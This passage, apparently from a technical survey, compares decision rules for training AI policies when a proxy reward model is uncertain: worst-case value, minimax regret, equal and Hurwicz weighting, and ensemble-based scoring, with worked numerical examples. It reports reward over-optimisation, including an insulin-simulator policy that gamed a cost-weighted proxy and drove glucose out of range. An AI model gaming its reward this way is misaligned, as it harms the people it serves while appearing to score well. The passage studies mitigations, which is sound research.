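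Liu and colleagues say they have no principled way to choose r when it is unknown. They suggest estimating it from a sample of the reference policy's outputs for which the developer has both the proxy's score and the true reward. In practice, careful human ratings might serve as the true reward. Fisher's z-transformation, a standard formula, then gives a confidence interval for the correlation. Suppose the correlation in the sample is 0.6. With 400 rated responses, the 95% interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.66, and using the lower end instead of 0.6 reduces the guaranteed gain from 0.21 to 0.07. With 100 responses, the interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71 and the guaranteed gain falls to −0.08, so the smaller sample does not support the claim that training helped, even though the policy and the estimated correlation are the same.

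### A guarantee or a penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues had already proved a lower bound on the gain in true reward. In the same notation, it is

(1/r) · (A − √(1 − r²) · √χ²).

The paper uses the expression in brackets as a training objective, which rewards a high proxy score and penalises distance from the reference policy. For the policy with A = 1.5 and χ² = 3, the paper's bound is 0.19 at r = 0.6 and 0.58 at r = 0.8, below the guarantees of 0.21 and 0.68.

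Both formulas reach zero at the same correlation, √(1 − A²/χ²), so a developer can use either to check whether a finished policy is certain to beat the reference policy. But they can lead her to train different policies, because Laidlaw and colleagues' formula penalises all movement away from the reference policy, including movement that follows the proxy.

The worst-case value rule and the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues rank the ambitious policy above and a more modest one in opposite orders. The modest policy changes probabilities in exact proportion to the proxy's scores, with A = 0.4 and χ² = 0.16. At r = 0.6, its true gain is 0.24, whichever reward in the set is the true one. The ambitious policy guarantees only 0.21, so the worst-case value rule ranks the modest one higher. The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues is 0.13 for the modest policy and 0.19 for the ambitious one, so it ranks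 the ambitious one higher.

The methods also differ in how much the penalty grows as the proxy weakens. Relative to the proxy score, Liu and colleagues give the penalty a weight of √(1 − r²)/r, which rises from 0.75 at r = 0.8 to 2.29 at r = 0.4. With a normalised proxy, the weight used by Laidlaw and colleagues rises only from 0.60 to 0.92.

Liu and colleagues cite earlier proofs that guarding against the worst reward is equivalent to ordinary training with an added penalty when each situation and action has its own separate error limit. Those proofs don't cover their set of possible rewards, because a correlation links the errors on different responses.

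Both methods differ from standard practice, which penalises the KL divergence. KL grows slowly when a policy makes a few responses much more likely. In the example with 100 responses, moving from the policy that spreads its probability over ten responses to the one that always gives the top response raises KL from 2.3 to 4.6 and χ² from 9 to 99. A policy can therefore concentrate on a handful of overrated responses with only a modest increase in KL, even though its worst-case value falls sharply.

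In their language-model setting, Laidlaw and colleagues measured a median true reward of 16.94 with the χ² penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, against 16.37 for the base policy. The gap of 0.13 between the penalties is smaller than the standard deviation across KL runs, which was 0.27. They also reported the strength of each penalty that gave the best true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that a developer can't choose the strength this way, because she can't observe the true reward during training.

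Whether the penalty applies to single actions or to the situations they lead to matters more for systems that act over many steps. In the insulin simulator, the proxy put weight on the cost of insulin, while the true reward measured the patient's health. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions but drove glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Penalties on actions did not improve on the base policy's true reward of −72.6 thousand. A χ² penalty on the occupancy measure raised it to −47.6 thousand, close to the −43.4 thousand the researchers obtained by training on the true reward. They expect the distinction to matter for language models too, once developers train them over long conversations or with tools.

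### Absurd rewards in the uncertainty set

One objection to the method is that many of the rewards it guards against are functions no person could hold as a goal, because the set contains every function with the right correlation. The worst reward in the set depends on the policy, because it gives the lowest values to the responses whose probability the policy has raised most, after allowing for their proxy scores. People's goals for an AI system don't change in this way with the policy a developer picks. A policy trained against such rewards may give up real improvements to avoid harms that could never happen.

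The correlation already excludes some extreme cases. With separate limits on each response, every response could have its worst value at once. A correlation rules this out because the true reward must still follow the proxy to the stated degree over the reference policy's outputs.

Liu and colleagues take the objection seriously enough to offer a second version of their method. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features,

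T(x, y) = θ₁φ₁(x, y) + θ₂φ₂(x, y) + … ,

where the φ's are measurable features and the θ's are unknown weights that cannot be negative. In traffic, the features might be speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The weights must still give the true reward a correlation of r with the proxy, and the method looks for the worst weights instead of the worst function. The developer can read those weights and see which feature the policy is most likely to sacrifice.

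A small invented example shows how much this can help. Suppose a proxy measures only the clarity of a response, and the developer believes that people care about clarity and accuracy. Over the reference policy's outputs the two features are uncorrelated, and each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If r is 0.6, the weight on clarity must be 0.6. The weight on accuracy must then be 0.8, because the squares of the weights have to add up to 1. Only one true reward is left in the set. Suppose the policy with A = 1.5 and χ² = 3 has raised average clarity by 1.5 and lowered average accuracy by 0.5. Its true gain is

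0.6 × 1.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5,

more than twice the 0.21 that the correlation guarantees by itself.

The extra 0.29 depends entirely on the list of features. Suppose people actually care about clarity and about whether advice is safe to follow, a feature that the developer left out. Safety is also uncorrelated with the other features, and the policy has lowered it by 0.7, which is possible with χ² = 3. If the true weights are 0.6 on clarity and 0.8 on safety, the proxy still has a correlation of 0.6 with the true reward, so the audit gives no warning. The true gain is

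0.6 × 1.5 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.34.

The promised 0.5 was wrong, while the wider set's guarantee of 0.21 still holds.

Liu and colleagues found the same weakness when they scored their linear policies using features withheld from training. In both settings they tried, the worst-case result fell from above the reference policy's average to below it. They also had difficulty listing features for the insulin simulator. Without medical expertise, they could not tell which combination of its many health measures represented a patient's health, so they did not use the linear version there. They did not use it for the language model either, because the proxy and the true reward were each a single score.

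When developers turned to proxies for language models in general, they lacked something much like a complete list of what makes a response good. A developer can still calculate both guarantees. In the example, she can count on a gain of 0.21 if the correlation is right, but on 0.5 only if her list also includes everything important.

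## Guarding against the worst regret

Suppose a developer runs a system with a known true quality of 60, and she could replace it with a new one whose quality is between 58 and 90. Under the worst-case value rule, she keeps the old system, because 60 is more than 58. If the new system's quality is actually 90, she has given up 30 points to avoid a possible loss of 2.

The worst-case regret rule, or minimax regret, accounts for both kinds of mistake. Keeping the old system has a maximum regret of 30 and switching has a maximum of 2, so switching is the better choice under this rule. Regret is measured against the best result attainable in the same circumstances, so a bad outcome that no option could have avoided doesn't count against any of them.

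The statistician Leonard Savage suggested the regret rule in the early 1950s, although *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* notes that he didn't endorse it. He also complained that the worst-case value rule is far too pessimistic, and Manski made a similar complaint in 2004. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* proves a general version of their point. A policy maker choosing between a new policy and the status quo has to decide how she will use some noisy data before she sees them. If the status quo has a known value and the new policy might be harmful, under the worst-case value rule she keeps the status quo whatever the data show, because any other plan has some chance of adopting the new policy when it is harmful. A developer who followed this rule would have no reason to audit a new system. Under the regret rule, she also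 has to count the improvements she would miss.

### Regret in the three-model example

For reward models A, B and C, each kind of prompt is a possible deployment, and each model's value can fall anywhere within its range. The regret from choosing a model is largest when its value is at its lowest and its best rival's value is at its highest.

| Reward model | Current prompts | Shifted prompts | Largest regret |
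|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 − 70 = 22 | 65 − 60 = 5 | 22 |
| B | 92 − 80 = 12 | 65 − 52 = 13 | 13 |
| C | 0 | 64 − 35 = 29 | 29 |

This rule leads to B, whereas the worst-case value rule led to A. A is safe on shifted prompts but could fall 22 points short of C on current ones.

To use regret, the developer also needs the other systems' upper limits and has to know whether the values are linked. Suppose one unknown moved all three systems from their lowest values to their highest together. The lowest values would not change, but the largest regrets would then be 20, 10 and 25. B's would still be the smallest, but the figures would be lower because B could no longer be at its worst while C was at its best.

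### Why regret can call for randomising

Suppose a reward model scores two responses to a prompt at 1 and 0, and either score may be off by up to 1. The first response is worth between 0 and 2, and the second between −1 and 1. Under the worst-case value rule, the policy always gives the first response, because its lowest possible value is higher. If the first is actually worth 0 and the second 1, the policy loses 1. Always giving the second could lose as much as 3.

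A policy can also choose between the two responses at random. If it gives the first response with probability p, its expected regret is p × 1 when the second is better by 1, and (1 − p) × 3 when the first is better by 3. Raising p increases the first figure and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. That happens at p = 0.75, where the largest expected regret is 0.75, compared with 1 for always giving the first response.

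Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, gives the general formula. If the first option could be better by at most a and the second by at most b, the rule chooses the first with probability

a / (a + b),

and the largest expected regret is ab / (a + b), which is below both a and b. Without randomising, the best the rule can do is the smaller of a and b.

In the earlier example with scores of 8 and 7, the worst-case value rule always chooses the first response. The regret rule chooses it 62.5% of the time if the scores could be off by 2, and 51% of the time if they could be off by 20, so it splits its choices more evenly when the reward model is less accurate.

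These figures are averages, so a user who receives one response may still get the worse of the two. This is a small problem for a language model, since its policy already assigns probabilities to responses and it answers many prompts. The problem is larger when choosing a reward model, because the developer will probably train only one system. Randomising also gains little there, since the best mix of A, B and C picks B about 91% of the time and lowers the largest expected regret only from 13 to about 12.

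*Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (Yata, 2023) derives an exact rule for minimising the worst regret when choosing between two options, given data with normally distributed errors of known size. The rule randomises only if the range that would remain with unlimited data is wide compared with the sampling error. One explanation is that noisy data already make the choice partly random, so a developer with very noisy data doesn't need to add more randomness.

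Suppose an audit estimates one system's lead over another with a standard error of 2 points, and the lead in deployment may differ from the lead the audit measures by up to k points. In the main example of *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, which has the same form, the threshold for k is √(π/2), or about 1.25, standard errors, which is about 2.5 points here. If k is 2, it falls below the threshold, so the developer picks the system that did better in the audit.

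When k is 5, she has to randomise for some results, and there is no longer a single optimal plan. Under one optimal plan, the probability of picking the apparent winner rises in a straight line from 50% at an estimated lead of 0 to 100% at a lead of about 4.9 points. Under another, it follows a smooth curve that never reaches 100%. At an estimated lead of 5 points, the straight-line plan always picks the apparent winner, while the curved one picks it 93% of the time. Both plans have the same largest regret, and so does any mixture of the two. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* recommends the straight-line plan because it randomises least often.

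### An error budget for each prompt

Wang and colleagues apply the rule to a language model's responses. They set a limit δ on the total error for each prompt. After the developer chooses a policy, an imagined adversary picks the true rewards within that limit that maximize the developer's regret.

The adversary could lower the reward of a response the policy favours or raise the reward of one it neglects. Lowering response j by δ reduces the policy's average by δ times the probability of j. Raising response i by δ improves the best attainable result by δ, and the policy receives only a share π_i of that, so regret grows by δ(1 − π_i). The probability of j cannot exceed 1 − π_i, so raising a reward always does at least as much harm. The adversary's best reply is to spend the whole budget on one response, and the largest regret is

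δ + max_i (P_i − δπ_i) − Σ_i π_i P_i,

where P_i is the proxy's score for response i. The adversary's target is the response with the highest P_i − δπ_i, meaning one that scores well but has too little probability.

The best policy therefore gives some probability to the strongest rivals of the top response. Wang and colleagues show that it has a *water-filling* form. There is a threshold t, and every response that scores above t, apart from the top one, gets probability

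(P_i − t) / δ.

The top response gets the rest. In most cases, the threshold t is chosen so that the amounts by which scores exceed it add up to the budget δ. A larger budget lowers the threshold, so more responses receive a share.

If three responses score 1, 0.8 and 0 and the budget is 0.5, the threshold is 0.65, because the first two scores exceed it by 0.35 and 0.15, which add up to 0.5. The first response gets 0.35 / 0.5 = 70%, the second gets 30% and the third gets nothing. With a budget of 2, the threshold falls to about −0.07 and the shares are about 53%, 43% and 3%. The second response gets a share only once the budget exceeds 0.2, and the third only once it exceeds 1.8.

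Hedging can also do more harm than good. Suppose the top response scores 1 and three rivals each score 0.8, again with a budget of 0.5. To hedge, the policy would have to move probability to all three rivals, each of which scores 0.2 lower on the proxy. Those gaps add up to 0.6, which is more than the budget, so the threshold rises to 0.8 and the policy gives the top response every time.

The same formula covers the earlier case in which either of two scores could be off by 1. Wang and colleagues show that a limit of ε on each response gives the same regret policy as a total budget of 2ε, so the budget here is 2, and the formula gives the 75/25 mix.

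### Why regret keeps more of the proxy's ranking

With a total error budget, the worst-case value rule hedges too, which it didn't do when each response had its own limit. A total budget does the most damage to a policy when it all falls on the policy's most likely response. The worst-case value rule therefore maximises

Σ_i π_i P_i − δ · max_i π_i.

For scores of 1, 0.8 and 0 and a budget of 0.5, this gives shares of 50%, 50% and 0%. The table compares that policy with the regret policy and with one that treats the proxy as accurate.

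| Policy | Shares (%) | Average proxy score | Lowest average true reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the proxy | 100 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Worst-case regret | 70 / 30 / 0 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Worst-case value | 50 / 50 / 0 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The worst-case value policy has a larger possible regret than the policy that trusts the proxy completely. Its penalty depends only on the size of the largest share, not on which response receives it. It gives the first two responses equal shares even though the proxy prefers one of them. With a budget of 2, it gives each response one third, including the one that scores 0, while the regret policy gives that response 3%. As the budget grows further, the regret policy also approaches equal shares, but at any finite budget it never gives a higher-scoring response a smaller share.

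Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks the responses correctly, the regret policy's true reward is at least as high as the worst-case value policy's. This holds even if the proxy is wrong about how much better one response is than another.

That is a strong condition to place on a proxy known to have errors. Suppose the proxy reverses the top two responses, so that the one it ranks first has a true reward of 0.8 and the other has a true reward of 1. The total error is 0.4, within the budget of 0.5. The regret policy then earns 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.86, compared with 0.94 if the scores had been exactly right. The worst-case value policy earns 0.90 in both cases. A developer who expects over-optimisation has particular reason to doubt the order at the top, because overrated responses collect there.

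Wang and colleagues' second argument doesn't require a correct ranking. The worst-case value rule penalizes a policy for every response whose reward is uncertain. The regret rule penalizes it only where it differs from a policy that could turn out to be better. If every plausible policy gives the same answer to a prompt half the time, an error in that answer's reward affects them all equally and cancels out when they are compared. The two rules therefore have guarantees of different forms. The regret guarantee can be tighter, but comparing upper limits on loss doesn't establish which policy will do better.

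The exact solution also assumes the developer can set the probabilities for each prompt separately. But a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts and has too many possible responses to list. Wang and colleagues therefore approximate the rule during training. They sample a group of responses and add a bonus to the proxy's scores that favours responses with both a high score and a low probability. They let the budget grow as the policy moves away from the reference policy. In their experiments, this method reached a higher gold reward than the worst-case value rule.

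### Rewards known only as intervals

Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier applied regret to *Markov decision processes*, a standard model of tasks with many steps. At each step an agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, the developer knows the reward for each combination of state and action only as an interval.

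The method alternates between two calculations. The first finds the policy whose largest regret across a short list of possible reward functions is smallest. The second searches all the intervals for the reward function that gives that policy the most regret, and adds it to the list. When the search finds no reward function that gives the policy more regret than those already on the list, the policy minimizes the largest regret over all the intervals. If that regret is δ, no other policy can beat this one by more than δ, whichever rewards in the intervals are the true ones.

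Regan and Boutilier also used regret to decide which intervals to narrow. A person judges whether a particular reward is at least the midpoint of its interval, so either answer halves the interval. Their program picks a reward that is uncertain and that comes into play often, either under the current policy or under the rival policy that could outperform the current one by the most.

The tests used 20 randomly generated problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. After fewer than 100 questions on average, the largest regret was zero, so the program had found a policy that was certainly optimal. The intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length. A simpler method that always asked about the widest interval reduced the total length to 15.6%, but it reduced regret more slowly. Policies chosen to minimize the largest regret were also much closer to the true optimum than policies chosen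 to maximize worst-case value.

In a larger test, the program had to allocate computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered roughly 12% of the combinations. When the program used the worst-case value rule instead of regret, its questions covered just over 68%. These problems were small simulations in which the person always answered correctly, whereas human labellers sometimes make mistakes.

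A developer could use the same idea to plan an audit. In the three-model example, B's largest regret, 13, comes from B's lowest value and C's highest value on shifted prompts. A better estimate of either value could reduce that regret, but more data on how A performs on current prompts could not.

### A new option can reverse the choice

Suppose someone offers the developer another reward model, E, which produces a system with a quality of 40–45 on current prompts and 75–80 on shifted ones. A's largest regret stays at 22, but B's rises to 80 − 52 = 28 and C's to 45. E's is 52, so the rule now picks A. The developer has switched from B to A because of a model she will not use, and many people find that irrational. The worst-case value rule would have picked A with or without E.

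Defenders of regret can reply that E matters because it shows that a quality of at least 75 was attainable on shifted prompts, which makes B's weakness there a larger missed opportunity. By contrast, adding the inferior model D could not change the other models' regret, because A always beats D and so D is never the best available.

The reply is somewhat persuasive, but in practice anyone who can add a specialised model to the list can influence the result. The developer should at least settle the list before calculating and include only systems she could deploy. Choosing a policy raises the same issue. In part of their analysis, Wang and colleagues compare a policy only with others that stay within a given distance of the initial model, and a different distance could lead to a different choice.

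### Regret is hard to compute

Regan and Boutilier needed only two linear programs to apply the worst-case value rule, and computers solve these quickly. Their exact regret calculation was practical only for small problems, but an approximation was much faster and had an average error well under 10%. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) proposes another algorithm for the same kind of problem.

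*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that minimizing the worst-case regret is NP-hard when there is a finite list of possible environments and the policy must be a fixed choice of action in each state. No known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, so faster computers will not remove the difficulty.

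Some cases are easier to compute. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) breaks a policy's regret into steps. The gap at each step is how much worse an action is than the best one available, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards, and the expected gaps add up to the total regret. Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, reports that this step-by-step method gives the exact answer when the uncertainties are independent. An unknown reward function often doesn't meet that condition, since the same function applies at every step. Regan and Boutilier rejected a step-by-step approach because it would let the adversary change the rewards along the way. Yata's rule for two options and the water-filling rule for a single prompt are both easy to compute, so difficulty of computation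 is a much weaker objection for a chatbot that gives one response than for a system that acts over many steps.

Lutz and colleagues also consider preparing several policies and choosing among them once the environment is known. In all their tests, adding a second policy reduced regret the most, often to almost zero. A second system also helps in the three-model example. If the developer could train two systems and pick one after learning which kind of prompt to expect, she would train A and C, leaving out B, the best single choice. She would use C for current prompts, with no regret, and A for shifted prompts, with a regret of at most 5. Her largest regret would fall from 13 to 5.

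### Weaker absolute guarantees

By choosing B instead of A, the developer lowers her guaranteed quality from 60 to 52. Similarly, the 75/25 mix of responses can average as low as −0.25, while always giving the first response guarantees 0. In return, she gets a limit on how much better any alternative could have been. That limit is of little use if a quality below 55 would harm users, because they experience the system's actual quality rather than how it compares with an alternative.

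Cui works out the lowest value and the largest regret for both rules in choices between two treatments, and shows that the rules can lead to different decisions. The worst-case value rule uses each option's lower limit, while the regret rule uses the limits on the difference between the options. Cui concludes that no decision rule is optimal by every criterion when the data leave only a range, and people with different attitudes to risk may reasonably choose different criteria.

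A small regret limit doesn't mean the choice is right, either. In one of Cui's examples, the same action is best for two groups of people. The regret rule, without randomising, picks that action when it uses one range for the whole population, but picks the wrong action for one group when it uses a separate range for each, even though both ranges are correct. A developer who applies the rule to finer categories of prompt could make the same mistake.

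If she has a minimum standard, she can apply it before comparing regrets. A standard of 55 leaves only A. With a standard of 50, both A and B remain, and she still chooses B under the regret rule.

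## Putting weights on the range

In the three-model example, the worst-case value and worst-case regret rules both reject C because it could be worth as little as 35 on shifted prompts. They would reject it however unlikely that value was. A developer who considers 35 a remote possibility may want it to count for less than the values in the middle of the range. She needs weights to do that, and the error range doesn't supply them.

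### Equal weights

The oldest approach gives every possibility the same weight. Gustafsson (2022) calls this the Laplace rule in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. With equal weights within a range, the expected error is the midpoint. If the two kinds of prompt also get equal weight, the overall expected error is the average of their midpoints.

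| Reward model | Midpoint, current prompts | Midpoint, shifted prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 62 | 67 |
| B | 82 | 57 | 69.5 |
| C | 91 | 50 | 70.5 |

This rule picks C, so three rules have now picked three different models from the same ranges.

The argument for equal weights is that any other weights would favour some cases without evidence. Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, note that equal probabilities are the only way to express complete ignorance within a theory of subjective probability. Sinn (1980) complains that the usual advice to assign probabilities and maximise the average doesn't say which probabilities to assign, and proposes equal ones for people who know nothing about the cases.

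C wins by only 1 point. With the same midpoints, A has the highest average if the probability of current prompts is below one third, B if it is between one third and about 44%, and C if it is above that. C would also lose to B if its average on shifted prompts were 47 instead of 50, a small change in a range 30 points wide.

Equal weights also depend on how the developer lists the possibilities. Suppose she divides shifted prompts into those from new users and those about new tasks, and the old ranges apply to both. Each of the three kinds of prompt gets a weight of one third, so A and B tie at 65.3 and C drops to 63.7. If she divides shifted prompts into three kinds, A wins. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) gives the example of an investor who splits one economic scenario in two according to whether there is life on Mars. Under equal weights, the split changes which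 shares she buys, and she changes back if she learns that there is no life on Mars.

Gustafsson agrees that this is a problem but argues that every plausible rule has to face it. The proof needs only three options and three cases:

| Option | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Cases 2 and 3 are identical for X and Y, so a rule that doesn't depend on how cases are split lets us merge them. X then yields 2 in case 1 and 1 in the merged case, while Y yields 1 and then 2. We have no reason to think either case more likely, so X and Y are equally good. Y and Z are also equally good, because swapping cases 1 and 3 turns one into the other. It follows that X and Z are equally good, but Z is better than X in case 2 and no worse in the others.

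A rule has to give up something to escape the contradiction. The worst-case value rule rates X and Z equally, since both have a lowest value of 1. The regret rule can also rate them equally, and adding an option can change how it ranks two others. Equal weighting ranks Z above X, but its rankings can change when a kind of prompt is split. The proof weakens the case for abandoning equal weights, although the developer still has to decide how to divide up her prompts. If she can estimate each kind's share of future use, she can weight by that share, so that splitting a kind also splits its weight.

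### Mixing the best and worst cases

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a different kind of weighting in 1951. His rule scores each option by

α · (worst value) + (1 − α) · (best value),

where α, the *pessimism index*, lies between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 gives the worst-case value rule.

Across both kinds of prompt, A's worst and best values are 60 and 74, B's are 52 and 84, and C's are 35 and 92. C has the highest score when α, the weight on the worst value, is below 0.32, B when α is between 0.32 and about 0.56, and A when α is higher. At α = 0.5 the scores are 67, 68 and 63.5, so Hurwicz's rule picks B, although equal weighting picked C. The rule uses only the two extremes, so C's score would be the same if its lowest value on current prompts were 36 instead of 90.

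Ignoring the middle of the range follows from conditions that many people find reasonable, even though it looks like a defect. Denœux reports Arrow and Hurwicz's proof that the choice can depend only on each option's best and worst values if splitting a case must not matter, adding an option must not reorder the others, and a few further assumptions hold. He considers this a strong argument for Hurwicz's rule. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) presents a simplified proof but still describes the focus on two extremes as too restrictive. In the table of cases, X and Z have the same extremes, so Hurwicz's rule cannot rank Z above X.

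With only two options, Hurwicz's rule can agree with the regret rule. *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (2021) applies Hurwicz's rule to the difference between giving and withholding a treatment. At α = 0.5, both rules choose the treatment when the midpoint of that difference's range is above zero, provided the chooser can decide separately for each kind of person. In the three-model example, B's lead over A is between −12 and 14, and its lead over C is between −13 and 27. The midpoints, 1 and 7, are both positive, so B wins each comparison, as it did under the regret rule.

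A developer can also mix the worst case with her best estimate instead of with the best case. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) trains a policy on λ times its performance under the ordinary reward model plus (1 − λ) times its worst performance across the uncertainty set. In the three-model example, with the equal-weight averages as the estimates, A scores highest until λ reaches 0.76, B scores highest from there to 0.94, and C scores highest only above 0.94, where the developer has to trust her estimate almost completely.

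### Three ways to score with an ensemble

For individual responses, a developer can go further and use a full probability distribution over the true reward. An ensemble gives her a rough one if she treats each member's score as equally likely to be right. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, define three ways to turn the members' scores into a single number for training:

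- *mean scoring* takes the average of the scores
- *minimum scoring* takes the lowest score
- *variance-penalised scoring* takes the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where the developer chooses λ

Suppose eight members of a ten-member ensemble score a response 1, and the other two score it 0. The mean score is 0.8 and the minimum is 0. The variance is 0.16, so with λ = 0.5 the variance-penalised score is 0.72. *Helping or Herding?* also tests the median, which is 1 here, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which is 0.4.

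Under mean scoring, a policy can still gain from a response that one member overrates. Minimum scoring prevents this as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response, but it gives a good response a low score if even one member underrates it. Coste and colleagues found that all three methods almost always did better than a single reward model.

### One formula from the mean to the minimum

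Hahami and colleagues derive a single formula that connects the three methods. They start from a distribution p over the possible rewards of a response and imagine an adversary who may replace it with another distribution, Q. The adversary wants a low average reward but pays a price of β for each unit of KL divergence between Q and p. The response's score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

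min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q‖p) }.

The adversary's best choice is to multiply the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/β) and rescale the results to add up to 1. Substituting this distribution into the expression gives

−β · log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the average is over the original distribution p and the logarithm is natural.

In the ten-member ensemble with β = 0.5, the adversary raises the weight on the two members that gave 0 from 20% to about 65%. The average reward falls to 0.35, and the penalty for changing the weights adds 0.24, so the score is 0.59. The table compares the formula with a common shortcut, the mean minus variance/(2β).

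| β | Formula | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.80 |

When β is large, the adversary incurs a heavy penalty for changing the distribution, so the score approaches the mean. As β approaches 0, the penalty nearly disappears and the score approaches the minimum.

The shortcut is variance-penalised scoring with λ set to 1/(2β). It matches the formula exactly when the rewards follow a normal distribution. The ten scores instead form two separate clusters, so the shortcut's result is too high at β = 0.5 and too low at β = 0.05. At β = 0.05 it gives −0.8, but no weighting of the ten members could produce an average below 0.

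Hahami and colleagues still recommend the shortcut as the default for small ensembles. A few scores give a poor estimate of a distribution's finer shape, and at small β the full formula is very sensitive to a single low score. A developer who follows their advice should at least check that the result isn't below the lowest member's score.

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, use the same formula to choose among finished responses without retraining the model. They show that this is equivalent to maximising expected utility for someone with a constant aversion to risk, whose utility from a reward r is −exp(−r/β). If β = 0.5, that person values the response that split the ensemble the same as one that every member scored 0.59, so she would prefer a response that all ten members scored 0.7, even though its mean is lower. In *DARC* the distribution mainly describes disagreement among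 people, so a low score may reflect someone's real preference rather than an error.

Adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to every response's score, so the ranking doesn't change. This suits reward models, whose rewards have no fixed zero. The scale of the rewards does matter, because doubling them all has the same effect on the ranking as halving β.

The developer still has to choose β. Hahami and colleagues set it equal to τ, the penalty weight on moving away from the reference policy, which leaves no extra number to tune. A developer who lowers τ to optimise harder then becomes more cautious about uncertain rewards, which is sensible if she fears over-optimisation. But they acknowledge that the two parameters serve different purposes and need not be equal. Setting them equal is convenient, but the derivation doesn't show that it gives the right amount of caution.

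### Are the weights invented?

The main objection to weighting is that the developer has to make up the probabilities, and in the three-model example she could justify any of the three choices by adjusting them. Someone who doesn't know where the weights came from may also mistake an average such as 70.5 for a measurement.

Even when people agree on a distribution, they still have to decide how to treat uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version of their formula, β · log E[exp(r/β)], in which uncertainty raises a response's score. For the ten-member ensemble at β = 0.5, it gives about 0.91, compared with 0.59 for the cautious version. They prefer the cautious version because they want to limit reward hacking, a goal that doesn't follow from the distribution.

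Defenders of weighting reply that every rule implies some attitude to the range, and that weighting makes that attitude explicit. Denœux shows that several of the rules belong to one family, in which the chooser sorts an option's possible values from best to worst and gives each position a weight. Equal weighting treats all positions alike, Hurwicz's rule uses only the first and last, and the worst-case value rule puts all the weight on the last. A developer who picks A for its lowest value has therefore also chosen an extreme set of weights. If she instead uses Hurwicz's rule and states that her α is 0.9, a colleague can ask why and work out which option she would choose at 0.5.

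This reply works better against the worst-case value rule than against the regret rule, which isn't part of that family because it depends on the other options. Stating the weights also doesn't make them correct. C's average of 70.5 depends on the weights, while A's guarantee of 60 holds under any weights.

Rough evidence about the weights can be enough, however. If the developer estimates from early usage figures that the probability of current prompts is between 60% and 80%, she doesn't need an exact figure, because C has the highest average throughout that range. She would still be relying on the midpoints.

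### What the approach needs from calibration

Hahami and colleagues suggest getting the distribution from either an ensemble or a Bayesian last layer, which replaces the fixed weights in the reward model's final layer with a probability distribution. With a Bayesian last layer, each response's reward has a normal distribution, so the shortcut is exact.

Whatever its source, the distribution must be *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities match how often the corresponding errors occur. For example, about 10% of true rewards should fall below the distribution's 10th percentile. Conformal methods can adjust the width of an interval, but a single interval does not determine how the probability is spread inside it.

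Ensembles often fail this requirement because their members share mistakes. In the earlier example, five reward models had errors with a correlation of 0.8. The variance among their scores was 0.16, but the error variance of their average was 0.84. With β = 1, the shortcut would subtract 0.08 from a response's score when it should subtract 0.42. Coste and colleagues trained the members of each ensemble on identical data and varied only the output layer's random starting values and the order of the examples, so a flaw in the data would affect every member. If all ten members score a bad response 1, minimum scoring gives it 1, and so does the formula at every β.

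Training can also harm a reward model's calibration. Hahami and colleagues point out that the usual Bradley–Terry training gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label. They recommend keeping the annotators' confidence and training with the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the recorded one. They also suggest that tuning λ by hand may compensate for poor calibration. Fixing λ at 1/(2β) removes that correction, so any error in the variance carries over into the score.

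A small β makes rare outcomes especially important. If 1% of the distribution lay at 0 and the rest at 1, the mean would be 0.99, but the formula would give 0.46 at β = 0.1. If 2% lay at 0, it would give 0.39. A cautious developer therefore has to know the probability of rare failures quite precisely, and may need thousands of labelled responses to tell 1% from 2%.

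## Seeking a compromise among several criteria

One reward model may agree with human labels more often, while another costs less to run or handles more languages. To combine these criteria in a weighted average, the developer has to decide how much agreement is worth a dollar of computing, and her colleagues may never agree on a figure. For such cases, researchers in multi-criteria decision making (MCDM) developed compromise methods, which pick the option closest to the ideal point. *Compromise solution by MCDM methods* (Opricovic and Tzeng, 2004) recommends one of them, VIKOR, especially for people who cannot state their preferences when a project begins.

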